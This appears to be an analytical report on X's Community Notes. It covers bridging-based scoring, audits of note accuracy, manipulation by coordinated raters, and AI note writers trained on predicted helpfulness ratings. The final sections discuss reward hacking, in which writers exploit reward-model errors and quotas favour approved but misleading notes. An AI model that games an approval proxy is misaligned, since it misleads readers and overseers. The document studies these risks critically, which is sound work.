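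A survey of Twitter users who were not in the pilot compared the methods. Some saw a tweet alone, others saw it with a note, and all said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the claim. Notes chosen by the 84% rule made them 22% less likely, which was no better than the average for all the notes tested. Republicans found the notes chosen by bridging about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

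In a second survey, in April 2022, the effect of bridging was about 26%. This figure is probably more reliable than the first, because the team had used the first survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that performs best in such a comparison tends to have benefited from chance. The second survey also included notes that scored slightly too low for publication, which may explain part of the drop.

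This is good evidence that the selected notes changed minds and appealed to both parties, but much weaker evidence that they were accurate, because a convincing false note would also have made people less likely to agree with a tweet. The team read the selected notes to see whether the choices looked sensible, but it gave no accuracy rate and acknowledged that notes "are not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy".

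### Why equally liked notes get different results

The penalty on the note score has a second effect, which depends on how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte works it out using residuals. A residual is the part of a rating that the overall average, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint match do not explain. For a note with *k* ratings,

note score = average residual × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

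The penalty works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings, each with a residual of zero. If the average residual is 0.6, the note score is about 0.32 after 10 ratings and 0.41 after 20. Raters like the note equally well in both cases, but it can be published only in the second.

| Average residual | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
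| 0.40 or less | never reaches it |

This caution is reasonable because ten favourable ratings could be luck, or the work of ten friends. But Laprevotte points out that the formula also has an odd effect, which is that a favourable rating can push a note below the threshold for publication. For example, suppose a note with 18 ratings and an average residual of 0.6 has just reached 0.40. A very generous rater, whose ratings average 0.7, then marks it "Helpful". The residual for this rating is only 0.3, so the note's score falls to 0.397.

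Many notes never get enough ratings to be published. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition in the rebuilt model except the 0.40 score. About a third of them, 178,783, would have reached that score with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least six months old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% had received none after the third. Whether a note is published can therefore depend on how many people see the post.

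### Where accuracy comes in

None of the four parts of the predicted rating measures accuracy, so a false claim lowers a note's score only if raters notice it and mark the note down. Raters tick tags, such as "Incorrect", to give reasons for their ratings, and X also uses these tags in several ways.

The most direct use of critical tags is what the Community Notes documentation calls tag outlier filtering. A note with an unusually high share of one critical tag needs a higher note score than the usual 0.40. Laprevotte also lists separate filters in X's main scoring model for "incorrect" ratings and for low diligence. Through these filters, an objection to a note's facts can count for more than an ordinary "Not Helpful" rating, but only if somebody has found the mistake.

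According to *COMMUNITYNOTES*, a note also needs two tags that fit its status, which X displays with the note as reasons. Without them, the note goes back to "Needs More Ratings". Tags that praise clear writing can meet this requirement, just as tags that praise good sources can.

Tags can also delay a note. The Community Notes documentation from March 2025 describes a statistical model that predicts whether a note will lose Helpful status soon after gaining it. The model uses the mix of tags, bursts of ratings, and the ratings of other notes on the same post. Every note waits at least 30 minutes, and one the model flags can wait up to 180. After that, the note's status depends on the ordinary scoring, so the model can delay a misleading note but can't block it.

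X also weights raters by their record of agreeing with others. According to the Community Notes documentation, contributors get more weight if they are good at identifying which notes people with different points of view will find helpful. This penalises spammers and zealots, but it could also penalise careful raters. If most people approve a polished false note and a few open the link and reject it, the algorithm counts those few as wrong. If this happens often enough, their ratings may stop counting towards other notes' scores.

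### Does agreement between camps indicate truth?

Baxter and colleagues treat agreement between opponents as a sign of accuracy. This inference depends on the two camps not making the same mistakes.

Suppose that each camp approves 60% of accurate notes and 20% of misleading ones, and that a fifth of proposed notes are misleading. If the camps' mistakes are independent, both approve 36% of the accurate notes and 4% of the misleading ones, so about 2.7% of published notes are misleading. If the camps instead make identical mistakes, perhaps because both trust a confident tone and neither opens the link, the second camp's approval adds no information. Both approve 60% of the accurate notes and 20% of the misleading ones, and 7.7% of published notes are misleading.

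The scoring formula works the same way. If a false note appeals to one side, the formula attributes most of its support to viewpoint, and the note score stays low. If it appeals equally to both sides, that support raises the note score, as it would for an accurate note. The note that scored 0.46 in the invented case would have received the same score from the same ratings whether it was true or false. Bridging therefore stops partisan falsehoods far better than mistakes that both sides share.

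The algorithm can also miss disagreements that don't follow politics. Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater a single viewpoint number, because a second one barely improved the predictions. If nurses in both parties reject a health note that everyone else likes, their objection doesn't line up with the political divide, so the algorithm averages it in with the other ratings. A small group of experts will rarely lower the average enough to keep the note from being published. The next section covers audits of published notes, which could show how common such cases are.

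### Accurate notes that readers never see

Requiring both camps to agree also keeps accurate notes off the site. The false rumour that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in Los Angeles was easy to check. DiResta explains that the Associated Press's automated feed added the new votes for Karen Bass and Nithya Raman 60 seconds before it added Pratt's, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either Bass or Raman. The county published its records, and the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

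DiResta counted 60 notes that X withheld on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views. The notes included eight that defended the rumour and 51 that refuted it. NoteTracker, a tool for searching the notes data, classed nearly all of the withheld notes as having plenty of ratings but no consensus. More ratings of the same kind would only have confirmed that the notes divided the two sides.

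The algorithm also kept the eight false notes off the site. But the posts were already spreading the rumour, so showing no notes favoured the people who had started it. DiResta argues that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check. She thinks the system works very well on scams, fake images and miracle cures, which no party backs.

A wider count suggests that few false election posts get corrected. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked for X posts making false claims about the November 2026 US midterms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 of the posts carried a note, and that NewsGuard put the share of false claims without one at 93.1%. That figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm withheld an accurate note, because a post may lack a note when nobody proposed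 one, too few people rated it, or raters were split.

X never displays notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, however accurate or highly rated they are. *Fact-check?* traces this rule to March 2022, when X stopped giving such notes any status because raters often said that the post did not need a note. X later allowed them to receive the other statuses again, but not Helpful. Contributors still write these notes, and the study found 2,981 of them on posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check in early 2026.

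### Biased and hostile raters

Nobody knows the correct status of every note on the real site, so wrongly withheld notes are hard to measure. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by running X's published code on simulated ratings. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a true slant, generated ratings from those, and checked whether the algorithm made the right decision.

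With 2,000 raters who each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. The researchers then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as on X. The algorithm withheld more than 40% of deserving notes in every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in generosity. This suggests that patchy ratings cause much of the increase, which fits Laprevotte's formula, although the two simulations also differed in how much the notes varied in quality.

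The algorithm also published notes that should have failed. These made up almost 80% of published notes when the notes were strongly slanted but the raters were not divided into camps. Results improved when raters tended to rate notes from the other side, as expected of a bridging method. Whether a note deserved publication depended on numbers the researchers assigned, so these percentages don't estimate how many false notes X publishes.

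Most worryingly, raters who deliberately mark down good notes can defeat X's filter. The filter removed most of these raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and did it consistently, they shifted the consensus that the filter relies on, and it stopped working. After that, only undeserving notes were published. These raters did not need to coordinate. In a separate test, a coordinated group of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress the notes it targeted.

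Columbia Journalism Review found one such attempt on X, in which the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note refuted a claim the channel had posted there, that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. An appeal like this falls far short of recruiting 12% of all raters, but removing a single note may take much less. In simulations with a rebuilt version of X's main scoring model, Laprevotte found that one hostile rating per note from an established account removed 24.4% of published notes, and five removed 66.4%. Getting a pending note published was harder. Five established accounts succeeded with 4% of the notes they targeted.

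### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes releasing more of the stuck notes by having X compare a new note's ratings with those of notes it has already published, instead of requiring a fixed score. The comparison uses four measures for each side of the viewpoint line: strength of support, strength of opposition, number of ratings, and number of ratings from people far from the centre. To pass, a note must do at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight measures, and no rejected note may match or beat it on all eight. It also needs a minimum amount of support, equal to about eight typical ratings, and must still pass if one strongly negative rating is added.

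This means that another favourable rating can no longer hurt a note, as long as the raters' own numbers and the list of precedents stay fixed.

Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, in the order they arrived. X had published 91,670 of these notes. The new rule would have published 105,019, including 69,074 that X also published, and would have published those shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier. It would have added 35,945 notes that X had not published and left out 22,596 that X had. Laprevotte suggests using the rule alongside X's system, which would keep everything X publishes and increase the total by 39%.

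Laprevotte judged the quality of the additions using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, which is sensible because people who seek out a note often have strong feelings about the post. In those ratings, 85.8% of the "Helpful" and "Not Helpful" answers on the added notes were "Helpful", compared with 86.5% for notes that only X had published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be chance. The additions were also less stable. Of those that the rule approved before their status locked, 34% no longer met its conditions once all the ratings were in.

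The rule also weakens security against accounts that try to promote notes. In the simulations, five friendly established accounts could promote 17.7% of pending notes instead of 4%, although one hostile established account could remove only 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%. Laprevotte tested a stricter version that narrows this gap but yields fewer extra notes and less of a head start.

The random raters answered the same question as everyone else, whether the note was helpful, and nobody checked whether the 35,945 added notes were true. They could have rated a well-written false note helpful as easily as the original raters did. The precedents carry the same risk because they include any misleading notes X once approved, and a new note can pass by matching those notes' ratings. Fact-checking a random sample of the added notes would show whether the rule adds accurate notes or merely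 popular ones.

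## How accurate the notes rated helpful have proved to be

Several teams have fact-checked notes that X published under its own rules, and their results look hard to reconcile. Reviewers in one audit called 97.5% of the notes accurate, but in another study a quarter of the Helpful notes failed a check against their own sources.

### Vaccine notes from 2023

The higher figure comes from an audit that Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2024. It covers the year from 12 December 2022, long before X allowed AI note writers. The Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, a press release from the team's own university, reports a pool of 45,783 notes, 657 of them about COVID-19 vaccination. The team randomly sampled 205 vaccine notes, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths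 mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged whether each note was accurate and how credible its sources were. Their accuracy judgements matched 96% of the time before they settled their differences. In the end, they rated 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate (about 200 notes), 2% partially accurate (four) and 0.5% inaccurate (one). "Partially accurate" meant that the note addressed a conclusion scientists still debated. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true share of entirely accurate notes could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

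The pool probably contained only notes that X had displayed, because *Fact-check?* counts more than 360,000 notes written by contributors in 2023, about eight times the team's total. If so, the notes in the audit had already passed the approval threshold. The audit is good evidence that a reader who saw a vaccine note on X in 2023 could usually believe it, but without rejected notes for comparison, it can't show how much the ratings contributed to the notes' accuracy.

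The subject matter also helped, because false claims such as the theory that vaccines contain 5G chips are easy to correct accurately. In *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, Allen and Ayers credit the result partly to a narrow focus on clear factual errors of this kind. About 51% of the sampled notes dealt with alleged side effects, 37% with conspiracy theories, and only 5% with how well the vaccines worked.

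### Health notes checked against their sources

Wu and colleagues studied health notes of every kind in a paper first released in October 2025 and later revised. They collected 30,791 English notes written on health posts up to August 2025. Raters had reached a verdict on only 3,713 of them, 2,971 Helpful and 742 Not Helpful. Of the Not Helpful notes, 634 had valid links, so the team sampled an equal number of Helpful notes for comparison.

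Software fetched each linked page, split it into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and kept the passage most similar to the post. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checked for relevance, meaning whether at least one passage helped a reader assess the post's claim. If so, it checked for faithfulness to sources, meaning whether the note distorted any of the passages.

| Result | Helpful notes | Not Helpful notes |
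|---|---|---|
| No relevant source | 68 (10.7%) | 181 (28.5%) |
| Relevant source, but the note distorted it | 89 (14.0%) | 172 (27.1%) |
| Passed both checks | 477 (75.24%) | 281 (44.32%) |

Helpful notes passed far more often than Not Helpful ones, so raters' verdicts clearly carry some information about sourcing. But nearly a quarter of the notes X showed to the public failed.

Part of the difference between the groups may come from the number of links, which averaged about 2.1 in Helpful notes and about 1.4 in Not Helpful notes. One relevant passage is enough to pass the relevance check, so every extra link is another chance to pass. If each link had the same, independent chance of being relevant in both groups, the extra links alone would raise the pass rate from 71% to roughly 84%. The actual rate for Helpful notes was 89%.

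By contrast, extra links make the faithfulness check harder to pass, because a single distortion is enough to fail. Even so, among notes with a relevant source, 84% of the Helpful ones were faithful, against 62% of the Not Helpful ones. This is the better evidence that raters prefer notes that report their sources accurately.

### A correlation of 0.32, in this sample only

The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, puts the relation between verdict and sourcing into one number. Among Helpful notes, 477 passed both checks and 157 failed. Among Not Helpful notes, 281 passed and 353 failed. In total, 758 passed and 510 failed, so

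*φ* = (477 × 353 − 157 × 281) / √(634 × 634 × 758 × 510) ≈ 0.32

This correlation is modest, and it doesn't apply to Community Notes as a whole. The researchers chose a sample in which half the notes were Helpful, whereas 80% of all the health notes with a verdict were Helpful. If the pass rates stayed the same, the correlation among all those notes would be about 0.27. The ratings would then have been a weak filter, cutting the share of notes with faulty sourcing from about 31% to 25%.

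The larger problem is that raters never reached a verdict on 88% of the health notes, and nobody knows how many of those would pass. If they passed as often as the Not Helpful notes did, the correlation between Helpful status and passing would be about 0.18 across all 30,791 notes. If they passed as often as the Helpful notes did, it would be almost zero, because Helpful notes would then be no better sourced than nearly all the notes X withheld. The sample also leaves out Not Helpful notes without valid links, which could not have passed.

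### What was wrong with the 89 notes

Two experts reviewed the 89 Helpful notes that distorted their sources and traced each distortion to one of three main causes. Invented notes can illustrate these causes, using a set of sources from the study about aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. For example, a post might blame aluminium pans for the disease, and a note might link to an article that reports no convincing evidence of a connection.

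- **Lack of support.** The note claims that steel pans are just as risky. The article doesn't discuss steel.
- **Misinterpretation.** The note claims that researchers are evenly split. The article quotes a scientist who says that few experts see any threat from everyday aluminium.
- **Overgeneralisation.** The note claims that scientists have proved aluminium harmless. A lack of convincing evidence for a danger is weaker than proof of safety.

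Misinterpreting a source misleads readers more than citing one that doesn't support the claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, and a reader who follows the link will at worst find nothing about it. A misinterpretation gives a false account of the source to readers, most of whom will never check it.

The experts reviewed only notes that GPT-4.1 had already flagged, so their review can't measure how many distortions the model missed. The model could also have flagged notes wrongly. The software gave it one passage per page, chosen for its similarity to the post rather than to the note. If the sentence supporting a note was further down the page, the model never received it.

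Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1's judgements by having three graduate students review 100 relevance decisions and 100 faithfulness decisions. The students' majority view matched the model's in all but one case. But they read the model's answer and reasoning before deciding whether it was reasonable, which is easier than judging a note from scratch. They also worked from the same passages as the model. Their agreement suggests that GPT-4.1 interpreted those passages competently, but it doesn't show that the passages were enough to judge the note.

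### How 97% and 75% can both be right

Chance can't explain the difference between the two results. Allowing for sampling error, the pass rate for Helpful health notes is between about 72% and 79%, well below the lowest plausible figure for the vaccine notes.

The results differ mainly because the two teams asked different questions. The JAMA reviewers judged whether a note was accurate, while the other team used GPT-4.1 to check whether a note's sources were relevant and faithfully reported. If both results held for a single set of notes, at most 2.5% of the notes would be less than fully accurate, while almost 25% would fail the source checks. At least 22% would therefore be accurate but poorly sourced. One example is the note that answered an invented warning about vaccines with a link to a general page on heart disease risk.

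The JAMA reviewers rated sources too, and found that 93% of notes cited highly or moderately credible ones. This is also compatible with the lower figure, because they rated the kind of source, counting peer-reviewed studies as highly credible and major news outlets as moderately credible. A page from the American Heart Association would presumably rate well on that scale whatever note cited it.

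The notes also differed in subject. Wu and colleagues included notes on diets, supplements, drugs, hospitals and public health policy, where the correct answer often needs qualification. It is much easier to make a mistake when summarising a drug trial in 280 characters than when denying a conspiracy theory.

The JAMA figure measures how often misleading notes pass the threshold, though only on an unusually easy subject. The lower figure covers harder subjects but measures faithfulness to sources, which is only part of accuracy. If doctors judged the 157 Helpful notes that failed, they could establish how many were false as well as badly sourced. From the error types, I think a fair number would turn out to be true.

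### Do raters reward fluent writing?

Wu and colleagues blame the sourcing failures on raters' preference for fluent writing, but they didn't measure fluency. A direct test would be to give raters a polished and a clumsy version of the same note and compare the scores. Raters in their study also favoured the notes with better sourcing, which counts against a strong form of the claim.

Some indirect evidence fits the idea. *COMMUNITYNOTES* covers notes on about 105,000 posts from 2021 to 2024. The most common reasons attached to Helpful notes were that they were clear, gave important context and addressed the claim. Good sources were a less common reason. The most common reasons attached to unhelpful notes were that the note was not needed, missed key points, or contained opinion, speculation or bias. A rater can give any of the most common reasons without opening a link.

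Wu and colleagues also trained a small medical language model to predict raters' verdicts from the post and the wording of the note, with the links removed. On 1,000 unseen notes, its accuracy averaged 81% across the two verdicts, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of what decides a verdict is therefore visible in the text. That could be fluency, but also tone, topic, or a false medical claim that the model detected.

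Wack and colleagues found a related pattern in their study of vaccine posts. When a claim was harder to check, raters were slightly more likely to fault the top note for missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or criticise its sources. Wack and colleagues take this to mean that difficult claims are hard to rebut completely. The same pattern would also appear if raters noticed gaps in a note but didn't look for errors in it.

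*Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) is the closest anyone has come to measuring style at scale. It used an automatic classifier to look for 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and straw-man arguments, in about two million notes, and averaged each note's ratings on a scale from 1 (Not Helpful) to 3 (Helpful). Notes with more techniques tended to have higher ratings, but the rank correlation was only 0.039, which is close to zero.

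Individual techniques mattered more. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva report Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random note with the technique outscores a random note without it, minus the chance of the reverse. Flag-waving had a delta of −0.142, guilt by association −0.088 and straw-man arguments −0.068, so raters tended to score notes with these techniques lower. The largest positive delta was 0.255, for consequential oversimplification, which roughly means arguing that one step will set off a chain of dramatic results. Causal oversimplification, or blaming a complex event on a single cause, had a delta of 0.115.

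It is encouraging that notes with flag-waving got lower helpfulness ratings, since patriotic appeals are an obvious way to win support from one side. The higher ratings for oversimplified notes are more worrying, because a neat causal story can mislead people on both sides. But the study doesn't establish that these notes misled anyone, since the researchers did not check whether they were true, and an accurate note of 280 characters may have to simplify. They also used plain averages of the ratings, not the note scores that decide what X publishes.

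A comparison using a classifier showed no sign that notes contain more persuasion techniques than professional fact-checks do. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the classifier read up to 512 tokens of each text and the typical note in *COMMUNITYNOTES* has about 70, so the professional articles had more room for such techniques.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Another way to audit notes is to compare them with professional fact-checks. Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, did this for the first eight months of the Birdwatch pilot. They started with 11,871 tweets with contributors' notes and 76,769 professional fact-checks. Paid workers then matched tweets to fact-checks of the same claim, which produced 2,208 tweets that both contributors and professionals had covered.

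Contributors did about as well as the experts in most settings, but were inconsistent on some topics. Laprevotte, summarising earlier research, writes that Birdwatch notes and fact-checkers agree far more often than they disagree. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from errors in matching tweets to fact-checks. In a test with 75 tweets that had a known match, the workers found the right fact-check for 63.

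Saeed and colleagues compared contributors' and experts' verdicts on whether a tweet was misleading, which is a narrower test than whether the note itself was accurate. A contributor could give a false explanation or an irrelevant link and still count as agreeing with the experts if their verdicts matched. Most of the notes also had fewer than five ratings, so the results are better evidence about the people who wrote notes than about the ratings used to select them.

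Saeed and colleagues compared raters' opinions of sources with scores from a tool that journalists use to grade websites. The two were correlated, but raters showed a marked bias on some political topics. A "high-quality sources" tick therefore warrants more caution on a political note than on a note about a natural disaster.

Contributors often cite professional fact-checks in their notes, which is why *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) describes such systems as hybrids instead of independent alternatives. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) treats the same reliance as an important caveat to findings that notes can be of high quality. If a note repeats a fact-checker's conclusion, the two will agree even when the fact-checker was wrong. Raters may still deserve credit for approving such notes, but their success would then depend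 on professionals continuing to check claims, and Meta has ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States.

### Notes on posts that Grok judged true

Professional fact-checkers check few of the posts that people argue about on X. In *Fact-check?*, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren used a much larger source of verdicts, Grok's replies to users who asked it to verify posts in January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts, judging 9,785 true and 9,257 false. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts judged false and 1.6% of those judged true.

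The data show the effects of contributors and raters separately, which the vaccine audit could not do. Contributors wrote a note calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Among posts with such a note, raters approved one on 27.5% of those judged false and 15.5% of those judged true. Both steps favoured correcting posts judged false, but the contributors' choice of posts made more difference (a factor of about 2.5) than the ratings (about 1.8).

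That leaves 152 posts that Grok judged true but that carried a note marking them as misleading. Wack and Warren had the AI model Claude classify the 171 notes on these posts by what their writers objected to, though nobody checked the classification by hand. In 64 of the notes (37.4%), the writer did not dispute the post's central claim, so the 152 posts should not all be counted as misleading approvals. Most of these 64 notes were objections to how the post framed a fact, while the others added context, corrected a detail or pointed out that the situation had since changed. One writer granted that "the core story is true" before correcting two smaller points.

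In another 98 notes (57.3%), the writer called the central claim false, so either the note or Grok must have been wrong. Grok is not reliable enough to settle which. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, an earlier version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). The low agreement among the fact-checkers suggests that many of these posts have no obvious verdict.

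Wack and Warren also had a second AI system, Perplexity, judge a sample of the posts. Perplexity reached a verdict on 177 of the sampled posts that Grok had called true, and it disagreed with Grok on 28 of them, or about 16%. If 16% of all the posts Grok called true were false, there would be about 1,550 of these false posts. If X displayed notes on them at the same 7.0% rate as on other false posts, about 108 would carry a note that correctly contradicted Grok. That is more than the 98 contradictions in the data, so Grok's errors could account for all of them. Perplexity makes mistakes too, and the two systems may share some, so the real number of wrong notes could be anywhere from very few to most of the 98.

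Timing may explain some of the conflicts. Grok usually answers within about a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first user asked Grok about the post. Note writers therefore often had hours more reporting to draw on. Only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note already had it when that first question came, so Grok was rarely repeating a published note, and its answers are a more independent check on the notes.

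As in the Birdwatch comparison, Grok's verdicts concern the post. They would not reveal a false statement in the note itself, which even a note on a false post can contain.

### Published notes that are not fact checks

All of these audits assume that a note makes a claim somebody can check, which Meta's version of Community Notes gives reason to doubt. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the US midterm elections of November 2026. About a quarter of them (1,669) concerned US politics. An AI model sorted the notes, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90% of its decisions in a sample checked by hand.

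Some of the political notes corrected false claims by politicians, whose posts Meta used to exempt from fact-checking. But Mantzarlis found that many notes weren't fact checks and often supplied unnecessary context or opinions. Raters who usually disagree can share an opinion as easily as they can agree on a fact, and they had found these notes helpful.

Notes that express opinions make an accuracy rate harder to interpret. An opinion is neither accurate nor inaccurate, so auditors must decide whether and how to count it. If auditors count every note without a factual error as accurate, a system could improve its score by publishing more opinions and fewer corrections.

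Meta's notes also can't yet support the kind of comparison that Wu and colleagues made on X. Meta's public dashboard links to about 40 recent helpful notes, and Mantzarlis had to gather the rest from the data feed behind it, which contains no rejected notes. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes, and researchers would need to see the other 94% to find out whether its raters pick the more accurate ones.

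## AI note writers trained on helpfulness ratings

People wrote most of the notes these audits examined. X admitted its first AI note writer on 2 September 2025, and by May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI accounts were writing half of the notes X displayed. Some of the AI systems behind such accounts have learned from past helpfulness ratings, a situation Li and colleagues warned about in 2025.

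### Training a writer on predicted ratings

Li and colleagues proposed the training method in the same paper as the warning, and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback. It is a form of RLHF in which the judgements come from everyone who rates notes, instead of a small group of labellers. A reward model would predict how various kinds of users would rate a draft. The developer would use these predictions to estimate the score the bridging algorithm would give the note, and train the writer to raise that estimate. Because the reward model predicts ratings separately for each kind of user, a draft that only one political camp would like would get a low score.

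Accuracy affects both this reward and the note score only to the extent that raters notice errors. If raters regularly mark down notes for a certain kind of error, the writer can learn to avoid it. The writer can also exploit mistakes in the reward model's predictions, as language models did in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Li and colleagues expected a writer that only maximised the predicted score to adopt a safe, bland style. They suggested an extra reward for notes with an unusual style or approach, which would make notes less dull but wouldn't reduce false claims. They also suggested training models to verify sources while writing, which would do more for accuracy. They thought X might have to adjust its algorithm to avoid giving too much weight to the polish of AI notes.

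### Earning the right to submit notes

X built the AI Note Writer API, which lets outside programs fetch posts, submit notes and read the ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and three of them also co-wrote the 2025 proposal.

A new AI writer has to pass three tests on its latest 50 notes before raters see any of them. At least 95% of the notes must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The third test uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past tags and statuses to estimate whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the writer's notes must score above the bottom fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than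 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these tests compares a note with its source. The note about Taylor Swift's bodyguard had a working link and an even tone, so a writer that produced 50 like it would probably have passed. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 submitted notes to raters. Five failed on ClaimOpinion, and the other 28 either never finished the test or passed it but published nothing.

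### Inside the Community Writer

X's own system, the Community Writer, is by far the largest user of the interface. Miller and colleagues describe the version that ran in June 2026.

| Step | Method | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing posts | A model scores each post | Chance of a Helpful note |
| Writing | Two Grok models research the post, then draft a note or decline | Evidence, and what raters have liked |
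| Picking a draft | ClaimOpinion compares up to three drafts from each model | Predicted approval |
| Helpfulness filter | A specially trained Grok model judges the draft | Predicted approval |
| Recent-notes filter | A model compares the draft with 200 recent notes | Likeness to notes that failed |
| Screenshot filter | A model compares the post's pictures with the note's sources | Evidence |
| Deletion | A model reads the first few ratings | Predicted approval |

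X supplies AI writers with posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok whether the post is true. The Community Writer's first model predicts whether a post will receive a Helpful note from anyone, based on its text, views and reposts, and on facts about its author such as follower count. In June the model discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed. Most of them probably needed no note, but they included about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which a person had written a Helpful note.

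The model learns from past outcomes, so a false post whose corrections divided the raters counts as a post that got no Helpful note. The rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes would be one example. A model trained on such cases will tend to skip similar rumours, even those that are easy to disprove.

Two models then research the remaining posts using web search, image retrieval and public posts on X. One is Grok 4.20, which works from detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues write that this training used what people had previously found helpful to teach the model to write notes people would find helpful. They don't specify the reward, so it is unclear how closely CN Grok follows the 2025 proposal. Either model can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or the model can't find good enough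 sources.

ClaimOpinion picks the best of up to three drafts from each model. This is best-of-*n* with a small *n*, and the highest of three draws from a normal distribution averages only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen drafts then go to the filters.

The helpfulness filter is another Grok model, which X trained to predict whether a note will gain Helpful status rather than whether it is true. It can search the web, so it may well look for factual errors. X makes this filter more lenient when more users have asked for a note. The recent-notes filter gives a model the 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 that raters rejected or the system deleted after poor ratings. The model is supposed to reject a draft only if it repeats a specific mistake.

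The screenshot filter is the most direct check of evidence, and applies to posts with pictures or video. A model receives images of the post, including stills from any video, and full-page screenshots of the linked sources. If a draft claims that a picture is old, a source must contain that exact picture. This rule would probably have stopped the note that dated new footage of a Boston protest to 2017, because no source from 2017 could have contained the footage. It might also have stopped the note that linked a collapsing building in Montargis to an article about an explosion in Paris.

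A draft that fails this check gets three more attempts and has to pass all of them. Suppose each attempt independently passes a well-sourced draft 90% of the time and a badly sourced draft 20% of the time. The extra attempts raise the well-sourced draft's chance of passing to about 97%, and the badly sourced draft's to only 20.6%. But if the model misreads a source the same way every time, repeating the check won't help. Miller and colleagues tested the models that choose posts and delete notes separately, but they give no error rate for the screenshot filter. Text-only posts don't go through that filter.

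Once the system has submitted a note, it checks the ratings every minute. A statistical model can delete the note after three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, or after five if it predicts this with less confidence. The model uses the ratings and tags from each side of the viewpoint line and from the middle. Some of the deleted notes will have been wrong, and deleting those quickly gives people less time to spread screenshots of them, as people did with the Boston draft. Others will have been accurate notes on divisive subjects.

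In June the system drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, counting repeat attempts, and submitted notes on about 40,000. Automatic steps, most of which predict approval, removed five-sixths of the drafts before any rater saw them. Around 3,600 of the submissions led to a Helpful note.

### How quotas reward approval

X limits the number of notes an AI writer can submit each day. The limit depends mainly on the writer's hit rate:

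hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes, and its net output of Helpful notes grows twentyfold. A good record also gives it access to larger feeds. X limits a writer to two notes a day if raters gave Not Helpful status to at least eight of its last ten notes that received a verdict.

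Raters are volunteers with limited time, so limiting the number of notes from a program that could write thousands a day makes sense. The rule also discourages errors that raters notice. But it counts a misleading note as a success if it is approved, and an accurate note that divides raters as a wasted submission.

Suppose a writer has 100 notes on its record and a hit rate of 15%, so it may submit 200 notes a day. It adds 50 accurate corrections of partisan rumours, and raters split on all of them. Its hit rate falls to 15 out of 150, or 10%, and its limit drops to 50 notes a day. If it had instead added 50 false notes, and raters had approved ten and reached no verdict on the rest, its hit rate would have risen to almost 17% and its limit to about 300.

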